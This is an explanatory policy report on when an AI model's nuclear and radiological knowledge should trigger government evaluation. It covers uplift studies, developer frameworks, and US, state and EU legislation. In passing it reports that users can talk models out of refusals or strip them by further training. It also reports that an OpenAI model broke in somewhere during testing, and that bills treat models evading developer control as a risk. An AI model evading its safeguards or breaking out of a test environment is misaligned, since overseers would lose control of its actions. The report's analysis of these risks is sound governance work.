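# When an AI Model's Hazardous Knowledge Should Trigger Government Evaluation

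## What is a capability threshold for hazardous knowledge?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a defined consequence when an AI model reaches it. For example, the developer might have to report to a government or submit the model for testing before release. The models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and work through problems in almost any field, including weapons science. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compares a threshold to the number of hot days that makes a heatwave, since each is a point fixed in advance on a scale with no natural break, above which extra precautions become necessary.

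At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would also work on defining such thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model. Most phrases in current use, such as "expert-level nuclear knowledge", are not that specific.

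### Nuclear and radiological hazards

"Nuclear" concerns devices that release energy by fission or fusion, and the material they need. "Radiological" concerns harm by radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion. *Radiological weapons* (1982), from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), makes the same distinction, describing weapons that disperse radioactive substances to injure people independently of any nuclear explosion.

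A dirty bomb combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of such material, calls it a weapon of "mass disruption". NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* states that a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. It adds that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and that the explosive itself would do more harm than the radiation.

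Regulators group nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones, under the abbreviation CBRN, partly because of precedent. A UN document listed radioactive-material weapons among the weapons of mass destruction as early as 1948, although UNODA's *Weapons of mass destruction* page now names only the nuclear, chemical and biological kinds. The four also have practical similarities. All require specialised science and hazardous materials, and an attack with any of them could injure many people or shut down part of a city. AI companies also group nuclear and radiological threats. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, run by the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers both, including attacks on facilities that process the material.

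A single threshold for "CBRN knowledge" would treat dirty bombs and nuclear weapons alike, even though knowledge makes up a very different share of the difficulty of building each. Hospitals and construction sites routinely use radioactive sources, under more than 22,000 US licences, though the NRC says most of this material would be useless in a dirty bomb. Enriched uranium is not available in this way.

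### Knowledge, capability, uplift and risk

Much of the confusion about thresholds comes from running together four things that evaluators measure, or try to measure, in different ways.

Knowledge is what a model can state correctly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides it into three nested levels, borrowed from a well-known set of test questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The outer level is general knowledge of a field, the next is expert knowledge of the discipline, and the core is knowledge specific to weapons. A model could do well at the two outer levels, which any good physics student needs, and poorly at the core.

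Capability is what a model can do with its knowledge, such as carrying a calculation through many steps or finding the fault in a failed procedure. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with public tools alone. It depends on both the model and the user, so the same model can give different uplift to different kinds of user. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts from technical standards.

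A high score on one of these measures does not guarantee a high score on the next. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-specialists write attack plans in all four CBRN domains, some with an Amazon model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. Across domains, they sometimes rated the instruction in plans written with the model as equal to an expert's, so a regulator judging by instruction quality alone would have flagged every domain. But the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

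The link between uplift and risk is just as loose. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from a Washington think tank, treats the feasibility of a particular harm as depending on what the actor already has, such as money, staff, materials and facilities, plus what the model adds. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it supplies no centrifuges, so a novice remains far from the point where the harm is feasible, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may come noticeably closer to it. Risk also depends on whether anyone intends the attack, and on safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving help it could give. Raman and colleagues want some thresholds to disregard safeguards because they lower the risk without removing the knowledge, and because users can often talk a model out of its refusals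 or remove the refusals by further training.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the tolerable risk first, using it to help work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then basing the decision mostly on the capability threshold. A regulator concerned with risk might prefer to limit it directly, as other industries do. They cite the British nuclear regulator, which considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But they think risk estimates for AI are nowhere near good enough for that, because they would rest on guesses about how attackers behave. Their recommendation seems right for nuclear misuse in particular, where there is no record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a frequency.

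### The six parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has six parts: a domain, an assumed user, a comparison, a measure, a cut-off and a consequence. Gupta and colleagues require evaluators to specify most of these before they start, because otherwise the results of different studies can't be compared. The consequence comes from regulators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives policymakers five linked questions, starting with the risks they want to counter and ending with the requirements they will impose on models above the threshold.

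A threshold needs to define its domain more precisely than a one-word label like "nuclear" does. The nuclear scenario in the Amazon study covered acquiring material and moving it across a border, but had no production stage. The study's finding on nuclear uplift therefore applies to something close to smuggling and hardly at all to weapons design.

The assumed user varies just as much. Participants in that study's nuclear arm needed no background and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science, whereas those in the radiological arm needed at least one college-level course touching on radiation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that names two users for a single "high" level: a specialist with a doctorate who wants to develop a novel threat, and someone with a general technical education who wants to develop a known one.

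The comparison is what the evaluator measures the result against. It may be the same person with a search engine, a panel of specialists taking the same test (their score is the expert baseline), or the models already on the market. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on existing models, because each release would then make a slightly more dangerous successor acceptable.

The measure is the test and its scoring. Gupta and colleagues used eleven-point scales for the accuracy and completeness of each step of a plan, along with graders' estimates of the probability of success. The cut-off is the value on that measure at which the threshold is met. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases its warning lines partly on expert baselines for WMDP questions, which are 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Because test results have a margin of error, whoever sets the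 threshold must also decide how to apply the cut-off. Raman and colleagues distinguish a rule that the average measured uplift must stay below the cut-off from a stricter rule that the upper end of the confidence interval must stay below it. A small study with a wide interval could pass the first rule but fail the second.

A rule that a government should examine any model with "expert-level nuclear knowledge" leaves a lot unspecified. The table shows what is missing and one way to complete the rule. The figures in the right-hand column are invented for illustration, and no government has adopted this version.

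| Part | What "expert-level nuclear knowledge" supplies | Illustrative completion |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | "Nuclear", which could mean reactors, medicine or weapons | Nuclear explosive devices and the material they need; reactor operation and medicine excluded |
| Assumed user | Nothing | A physics graduate with no weapons experience, asking in ordinary language |
| Comparison | An "expert" of no stated kind | Twenty specialists with at least five years' practice, who answer the same questions with a search engine |
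| Measure | "Knowledge", with no test named | Share of answers to a non-public question set that graders accept, with the model's safeguards switched off |
| Cut-off | "Level", which could mean the average expert or the best | A model score no more than ten percentage points below the specialists' median |
| Consequence | An "examination" of no stated depth | The developer notifies the government and provides access for a full evaluation before release |

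Changing one row can reverse the result for the same model. If doctoral students replace the practising specialists, the bar probably drops. If the graders test the model with its refusals in place, a knowledgeable model may score close to zero. The completed rule also tests only knowledge. Meeting the threshold doesn't show that a model can help anyone build anything, which is a good reason for it to trigger only a closer evaluation.

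### Triggers for evaluation and triggers for intervention

A trigger is the condition in a law, order or policy that starts government action, either evaluation or intervention. An evaluation trigger obliges someone to find out more about a model, while an intervention trigger obliges someone to require stronger safeguards, restrict who may use the model or hold back its release.

An evaluation trigger can be set lower than an intervention trigger because its mistakes do less harm. Evaluating a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and some effort from the evaluators, while intervening deprives doctors, engineers and students of a useful tool. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that crude indicators should carry light duties, and that the stricter the duty, the higher the threshold should be. They find the same pattern at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first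 checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a thorough risk assessment.

Microsoft's policy has two such stages. Its staff first run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as "leading indicators". They choose benchmarks on which the best models typically still score below 70%, so that the results can distinguish strong models from weak ones. A deeper assessment then rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and that rating informs decisions about safeguards and release. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar order, with a cheap benchmark first and intensive testing by specialists for models whose scores suggest danger. They add that developers would have a reason to measure badly if any detectable gain in dangerous ability counted as intolerable. Small gains should prompt more testing but should not be treated as intolerable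 in themselves.

An evaluation trigger can be set too low, though. If nearly every new model sets it off, it no longer helps testers choose which models need a full evaluation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that most of the models it tested were already above its warning line for biology. How low the trigger can go depends on how many full evaluations the testers can carry out.

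Three government bodies matter most here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's organisation for testing advanced models and studying their dangers.

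### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers first used training compute as the trigger for evaluation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, so measuring it doesn't test what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup> until the White House rescinded it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so the EU threshold equals roughly 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week.

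Compute thresholds are appealing largely because they are convenient. A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million, so the rule applies to companies that can afford to comply. A developer who trains with less compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model.

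A compute threshold is a weak guide to danger, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss, the error in its predictions during training. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships has exceptions, so compute predicts risk less reliably than it predicts loss. A compute threshold has three of the six parts, a measure, a cut-off and a consequence, but lacks a hazard-specific domain, a user and a comparison. Two developers could report the same compute even if one removed nuclear literature from the training data and the other added more.

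Developments since those laws were drafted have further weakened the link between training compute and ability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways in which ability now arises after training. A model can spend more computation on each answer, by reasoning at length or making many attempts. Developers can embed it in software that gives it tools and memory. They can also compress strong abilities into small models that run on a home computer. Ansari suggests that a result that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations from a model answering in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> from one that works longer on each answer, well below both legal thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the same threat to compute thresholds, but notes that many techniques for spending more computation on an answer reach a plateau, and that getting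 past it takes substantial research.

In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play. Ansari would keep it as a first filter. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower compute threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation at the time of use. That would cover more of the capable models, but a regulator worried about nuclear knowledge would still have to test each of them for it.

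## Is knowledge what stands between an attacker and a nuclear or radiological weapon?

Testing models for nuclear knowledge is worthwhile only if a lack of knowledge helps stop people from building weapons, and experts disagree about whether it does. A group without enriched uranium or plutonium can't build a nuclear bomb, however good its advice, so perhaps regulators should guard those materials and worry less about chatbots.

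### The materials argument

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it requires an industry. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, Stewart (2024) of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists the work that nuclear weapons production can involve: mining and milling uranium, enriching it, making fuel, running reactors, reprocessing spent fuel, designing and experimenting with the weapon, and manufacturing it. Stewart adds that each step needs a great deal of its own know-how. Few organisations other than states could do all this, especially without being noticed.

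A terrorist group could seek help from a state. *The potential terrorist use of large language models*, from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, notes that a state sponsor could provide materials as well as expertise. But the think tank rates terrorists' chances of obtaining the capabilities for a nuclear weapon as low.

Knowledge looks like less of an obstacle because so much of it is public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangers the company tests its models for. It states that basic information about weapons design is publicly available, while fissile material and specialised equipment remain significant physical barriers.

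The scarcity of fissile material limits the danger from technical knowledge but doesn't remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a one-in-1,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it succeeds, a one-in-ten chance of building a working device. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. A perfect technical adviser would make the device certain to work, which raises the overall chance tenfold, to one in 1,000. The chance can't rise further while the material stays so scarce. The advice would make no difference only if the group had no chance of getting the material. For a government that already has the material, the same adviser would raise the chance from one in ten to certainty.

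OpenAI describes the information and expertise for a working weapon as "significant, and classified", so an attacker lacks knowledge as well as uranium. A model that could work out what textbooks leave out would remove a real obstacle. A useful threshold would have to distinguish such a model from one that only repeats textbook physics and so changes little.

### Where a model could still help

A model might help someone obtain the material. Procurement, smuggling and planning all take knowledge, though little of it is physics. OpenAI's definition of a concerning nuclear capability allows for this, since it includes helping a user develop or gain "access to" a nuclear threat while escaping detection. There is little evidence of such help so far, since the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues confirmed no uplift in its nuclear scenario, which resembled smuggling.

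A model might also help with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and rarely write down in full. Stewart says the need for this knowledge is, in many cases, an essential barrier for novices attempting complex tasks. In 2024, he considered it an open question whether a language model could hold such knowledge and pass it on. If a model can, tacit knowledge is where it would add most to what a search engine offers. Governments already treat know-how as worth controlling, which would make little sense if only materials mattered. Stewart points out that export controls cover technical assistance with CBRN and other weapons technology, so a provider whose model gave such assistance to foreign nationals might be breaking the law.

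Some users also already have the materials or could make them. For a country with a civilian nuclear industry, expertise may be one of the remaining obstacles. The European Leadership Network raises the possibility that AI could give terrorists an alternative to state sponsorship. This seems only partly true for nuclear weapons, because a model could replace a sponsor's scientists but could not supply the uranium.

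One objection to building a threshold around states is that they are the hardest users to deny a model. Stewart thinks governments and defence companies may explore training their own specialised models for weapons production, which restrictions on a public chatbot would not affect. Restrictions would do more against a state without the skills to train such a model, or a well-funded group that had stolen material.

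### Stewart's five pathways

A regulator can use Stewart's framework to ask what kind of help a model adds. Its five "pathways" are types of assistance, and several could apply at any stage of production, from enrichment to final manufacture. He wrote it for CBRN weapons in general and left the analysis of each weapon type to later work.

| Pathway | What the model does | Stewart's judgement in February 2024 |
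|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Breaks production into steps and identifies the materials, equipment and expertise required | Adds little, because books and websites probably contain the same information |
| Technical assistance | Diagnoses a user's problem from descriptions, logs or images | Already possible with text logs, and perhaps soon with images and video |
| Code and simulation | Writes programs that evaluate a design or simulate a process | Likely to be one of the main areas of help, at first by operating existing specialist software |
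| Design | Produces working designs for parts | Apparently beyond the models of the time |
| Manufacture | Sends a design to a manufacturing service | Not yet possible, but would directly increase the risk of proliferation |

Besides the pathways, Stewart lists questions for evaluators. Can the model produce relevant output at all? Does that output add anything to what is online, especially tacit knowledge? Would stopping it be proportionate? Does the law already forbid it? Could anyone control it in practice when people can download open models? He concludes that restricting brainstorming would be disproportionate in most cases, because it would place some burden on legitimate users and hinder attackers very little.

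A quiz about weapons facts mostly measures the knowledge used in brainstorming, where Stewart sees the least added risk. The more serious kinds of help would show up in tasks such as finding out why a process failed or writing a simulation that runs correctly. A regulator who accepts his framework should therefore give more weight to troubleshooting than to recall.

Stewart's conclusions about design and manufacture apply to the models of early 2024, and he warned that their limitations might disappear quickly. By April 2025, OpenAI's biological evaluations included tests of whether a model could use outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online. A model that can place orders can help an attacker with some of the physical barriers as well as with knowledge. This matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because an attacker cannot buy enriched uranium online.

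### The radiological case

The materials argument is much weaker for radiological weapons. Radioactive sources are in everyday civilian use, and a dirty bomb needs no chain reaction, so an attacker doesn't need an enrichment plant or a state sponsor.

Knowledge may not be the main obstacle either, because a dirty bomb is far simpler than a nuclear weapon and an attacker might need little advice to build one. Still, if most licensed material is as useless for a dirty bomb as the NRC says, someone who knows nothing about radiation could easily fail, and a model's advice might prevent that. The Amazon study's radiological result is consistent with this, but a single study is weak evidence.

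Attackers could also strike a facility that processes the material, without having to acquire any themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's work covers such attacks, but the Forum says it will publish documents from that work only after specialists have carefully reviewed them. Outsiders may therefore see little of the evidence on how much models help attackers.

The likely harm from radiological weapons is smaller, and whether it counts as catastrophic depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most dirty bombs would fall far short of that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from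 a single incident. A dirty bomb that contaminated a business district might well cause $1 billion in losses without killing many people.

### How OpenAI classifies nuclear risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in a single "tracked" category with levels running from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI kept biological and chemical threats as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "research categories".

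OpenAI tests each major new model against the tracked categories, and a model that reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical threats must have sufficient safeguards before release. For research categories, the company promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where it can. If a model gave meaningful nuclear or radiological help, OpenAI says it might strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it doesn't specify how much help would prompt this, so the framework has no capability threshold, in the full sense, for nuclear knowledge.

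To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear risk fails. The scarcity of material and equipment presumably counts against its plausibility. The company's other reason, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, concerns measurement. That difficulty is little evidence that the risk is small, and it is a good reason for a government, which can work with classified information, to do the testing. OpenAI continues to train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it tests how well they refuse.

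OpenAI moved radiological threats along with nuclear ones, although the reasons hardly apply to them, since a dirty bomb requires neither fissile material nor classified design information. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, and that nuclear risks take priority because they are likely to be much more severe. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts the change as sensible prioritisation, on the grounds that biology is by far the largest of the four threats. That is a fair reason to work on biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's help with radiological weapons would be harmless.

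The 2025 classification still appears to stand. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 names all four CBRN domains as a systemic risk, but it repeats the argument about fissile material and classification, and its two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The reasons were a new model's cyber abilities and a break-in by one of its models during testing, not nuclear risk. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the 2025 version. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page dated from 7 October to 9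 November 2026 do not include a replacement.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has left nuclear weapons out of the bill it wants Congress to pass. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company's representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays that report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* lists the same three sources of risk, and neither account mentions nuclear, radiological or chemical weapons.

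A company spokesperson told reporters that the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* from June, which has the same gap. Anthropic (2026) asks governments to make developers test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those three. It chose these risks because their harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI in the near term. A nuclear explosion would be severe and irreversible, so its omission suggests that Anthropic doubts AI could plausibly help cause one in the near term, though it gives no specific reason. Anthropic expects that the list may need adjusting, and it mentions CBRN as a whole when recommending that governments and developers share intelligence about threats.

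In the compliance framework it published under California law, Anthropic describes how it assesses and mitigates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It evidently considers nuclear risk worth assessing, but hasn't proposed that Congress require every large developer to assess it.

If CAISI found that a model could give serious help with a nuclear device, that finding would not be grounds for blocking the model under the bill, according to press accounts. A finding that the model could help with a cyberattack on a nuclear plant presumably could be. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the bill would forbid any other department from suspending one, including the Energy Department and its NNSA. The bill would also override some state laws, including some of California's, and it is unclear from the reports whether developers would still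 have to publish how they handle nuclear threats.

### Which user should a threshold assume?

If materials are the main limit, a nuclear threshold should be based on how much a model helps trained engineers who work in a state programme or have a state's backing, and who already have fissile material or a way to make it. These engineers know the public literature, so the test would have to use problems that specialists find hard, and the cut-off would be high. OpenAI names no user for nuclear threats. Its "high" level for biological and chemical weapons assumes someone with a basic relevant technical background, but a nuclear test based on that user would measure help to people who could do almost nothing with the answers.

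Someone more worried about procurement would assume the attacker is an organised group with money and smuggling contacts but perhaps no physicist. The test would then cover planning and concealment, and a high score in nuclear physics would matter little. Someone more worried about tacit know-how would naturally assume a technically trained person who has equipment but is stuck on a practical problem. The test would then need to measure whether the model helps that person solve it when a search engine does not.

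Assuming a novice attacker makes most sense for radiological weapons. A person with modest training and no state support could plausibly obtain a source, but might fail without advice that a specialist would find elementary. A radiological threshold may therefore need a lower cut-off than a nuclear one, even though the worst radiological attack would be far less deadly.

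## What triggers do laws and proposals use?

Most AI laws and bills decide whom to cover by size, measured by the compute used to build a model and often also by the developer's revenue. CBRN weapons usually appear in the definition of the harms that a covered company must look for. These laws therefore cover a large developer regardless of its models' knowledge of nuclear physics, and they may not cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Two US bills are exceptions. A 2024 bill would have required a test designed by the government, and a July 2026 bill doesn't use compute at all.

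### Executive Order 14110

The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came close to a capability trigger. It covered general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This example includes two parts of a threshold that most later laws leave out, an assumed user (a non-expert) and a baseline (how hard the task would be without the model). A model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

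The order told the Commerce Department to turn the definition into technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their own safety tests. In practice, the reporting duty therefore depended on compute, and the department's proposed rule of September 2024 kept the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

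Biology probably got its own compute threshold because biological models learn from a recognisable kind of data, such as gene sequences. Nuclear knowledge is spread through ordinary physics and engineering texts, so a separate threshold for it would be hard to define.

### Two bills with government tests

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that people in the United States could use. A model also had to be either general-purpose or designed for outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Because either was enough, this test excluded very little. Any large chatbot is general-purpose, and developers are unlikely to use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model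 only for nuclear engineering.

The Commerce Secretary would have had to review the definition at least every two years and recommend changes based on what models could do in the CBRN and cyber domains. Only Congress could have adopted those changes, so an outdated number could have stayed in force through several reviews.

The Romney bill is unusual for its test, which measures uplift, though the bill doesn't use the word. Before release, every covered developer would have had to run an evaluation showing whether a model's outputs raised CBRN or cyber risk above a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered model. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed the evaluation, coordinating with the Energy Department and its NNSA. Officials would have judged the results against standard rubrics. They could have taken up to 90 days for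 a review and prohibited the release of a model whose risks the developer had not sufficiently reduced.

The bill would have let the office decide whether the "person" in the baseline was a physicist or a novice. That choice could have determined whether a model passed, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, partly in classified settings. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) on request, and those who deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill lists the harms to look for, including weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorist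 groups and loss of control, but it sets no pass mark, so a poor result would not break the law. Congress has not passed the bill.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One route to such harm in the definition is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon. Information already public in a similar form doesn't count.

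SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not specify a test for expert-level assistance. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own policy. A company can comply even if its nuclear threshold is very high or vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has no upper tiers for nuclear threats.

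New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The ban was an intervention trigger, but it came with no test. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds, which died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

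The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a lower compute threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. "Capabilities" here means general ability, so an otherwise ordinary model with excellent nuclear knowledge would not obviously qualify. Providers of models in either group must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

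The EU covers nuclear risk in its general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code describes it as significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The part about impact matters for nuclear weapons because it covers a model that helps a capable state programme, whereas the American order's example mentioned only non-experts. Signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities and say which tiers they would accept. Like California, the EU requires companies to set their own thresholds.

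### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of 2026, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act, copies much of California's law but changes its CBRN clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The bill keeps California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but replaces the criterion of expert-level assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available" in "the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

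This replaces an expert with the public record as the standard of comparison, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as public rather than how good an expert is. Suppose a user describes a fault in a particular piece of equipment and the model diagnoses it using textbook physics. On a literal reading, the help is not publicly available, because nobody has published an answer to that user's question, even though every fact in the answer is in a library. But a developer could argue that the diagnosis doesn't count, because the bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This ambiguity matters because Stewart's framework treats troubleshooting as more serious than recall.

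Coverage depends on compute and money. A frontier model is one above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. The duties then rise with the developer's finances over the previous three years:

| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
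| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

As in California, large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capability. The verification organisations would judge whether those thresholds are adequate by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. The bill does not quantify either.

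An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This power would help if training got cheaper and too many harmless models crossed the thresholds, but not if models well below them gained ability after training, as Ansari describes. If such a model turned out to have dangerous nuclear ability, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

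The bill also contains an intervention trigger: if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that the developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Penalties would reach $10 million per violation per day. Because catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, officials could use this power against a model that helped build one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's draft bill would not allow that.

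### Warner's capability trigger

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is the clearest exception to coverage by size because it sets no compute or revenue threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger the country's security, its economy, or people's health or safety. Warner took this definition almost directly from Executive Order 14110 but dropped the CBRN examples. A model that could help design a nuclear device would still plainly qualify.

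At least 21 days before release, the developer of such a model would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, access to the model, including its weights and any software needed to run it. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to comply before facing fines starting at $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the government would have no power to refuse a release or require fixes. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days. The trigger would therefore only start an evaluation, but that is still stronger than the current Executive Order 14409, under which developers submit models voluntarily.

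### Congress since October 2026

A third proposal, from the Senate, has stalled without a published text. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for the most advanced models. The bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in court. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so nuclear weapons seem to have been central to the talks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The level of capability that would justify blocking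 a model is unknown.

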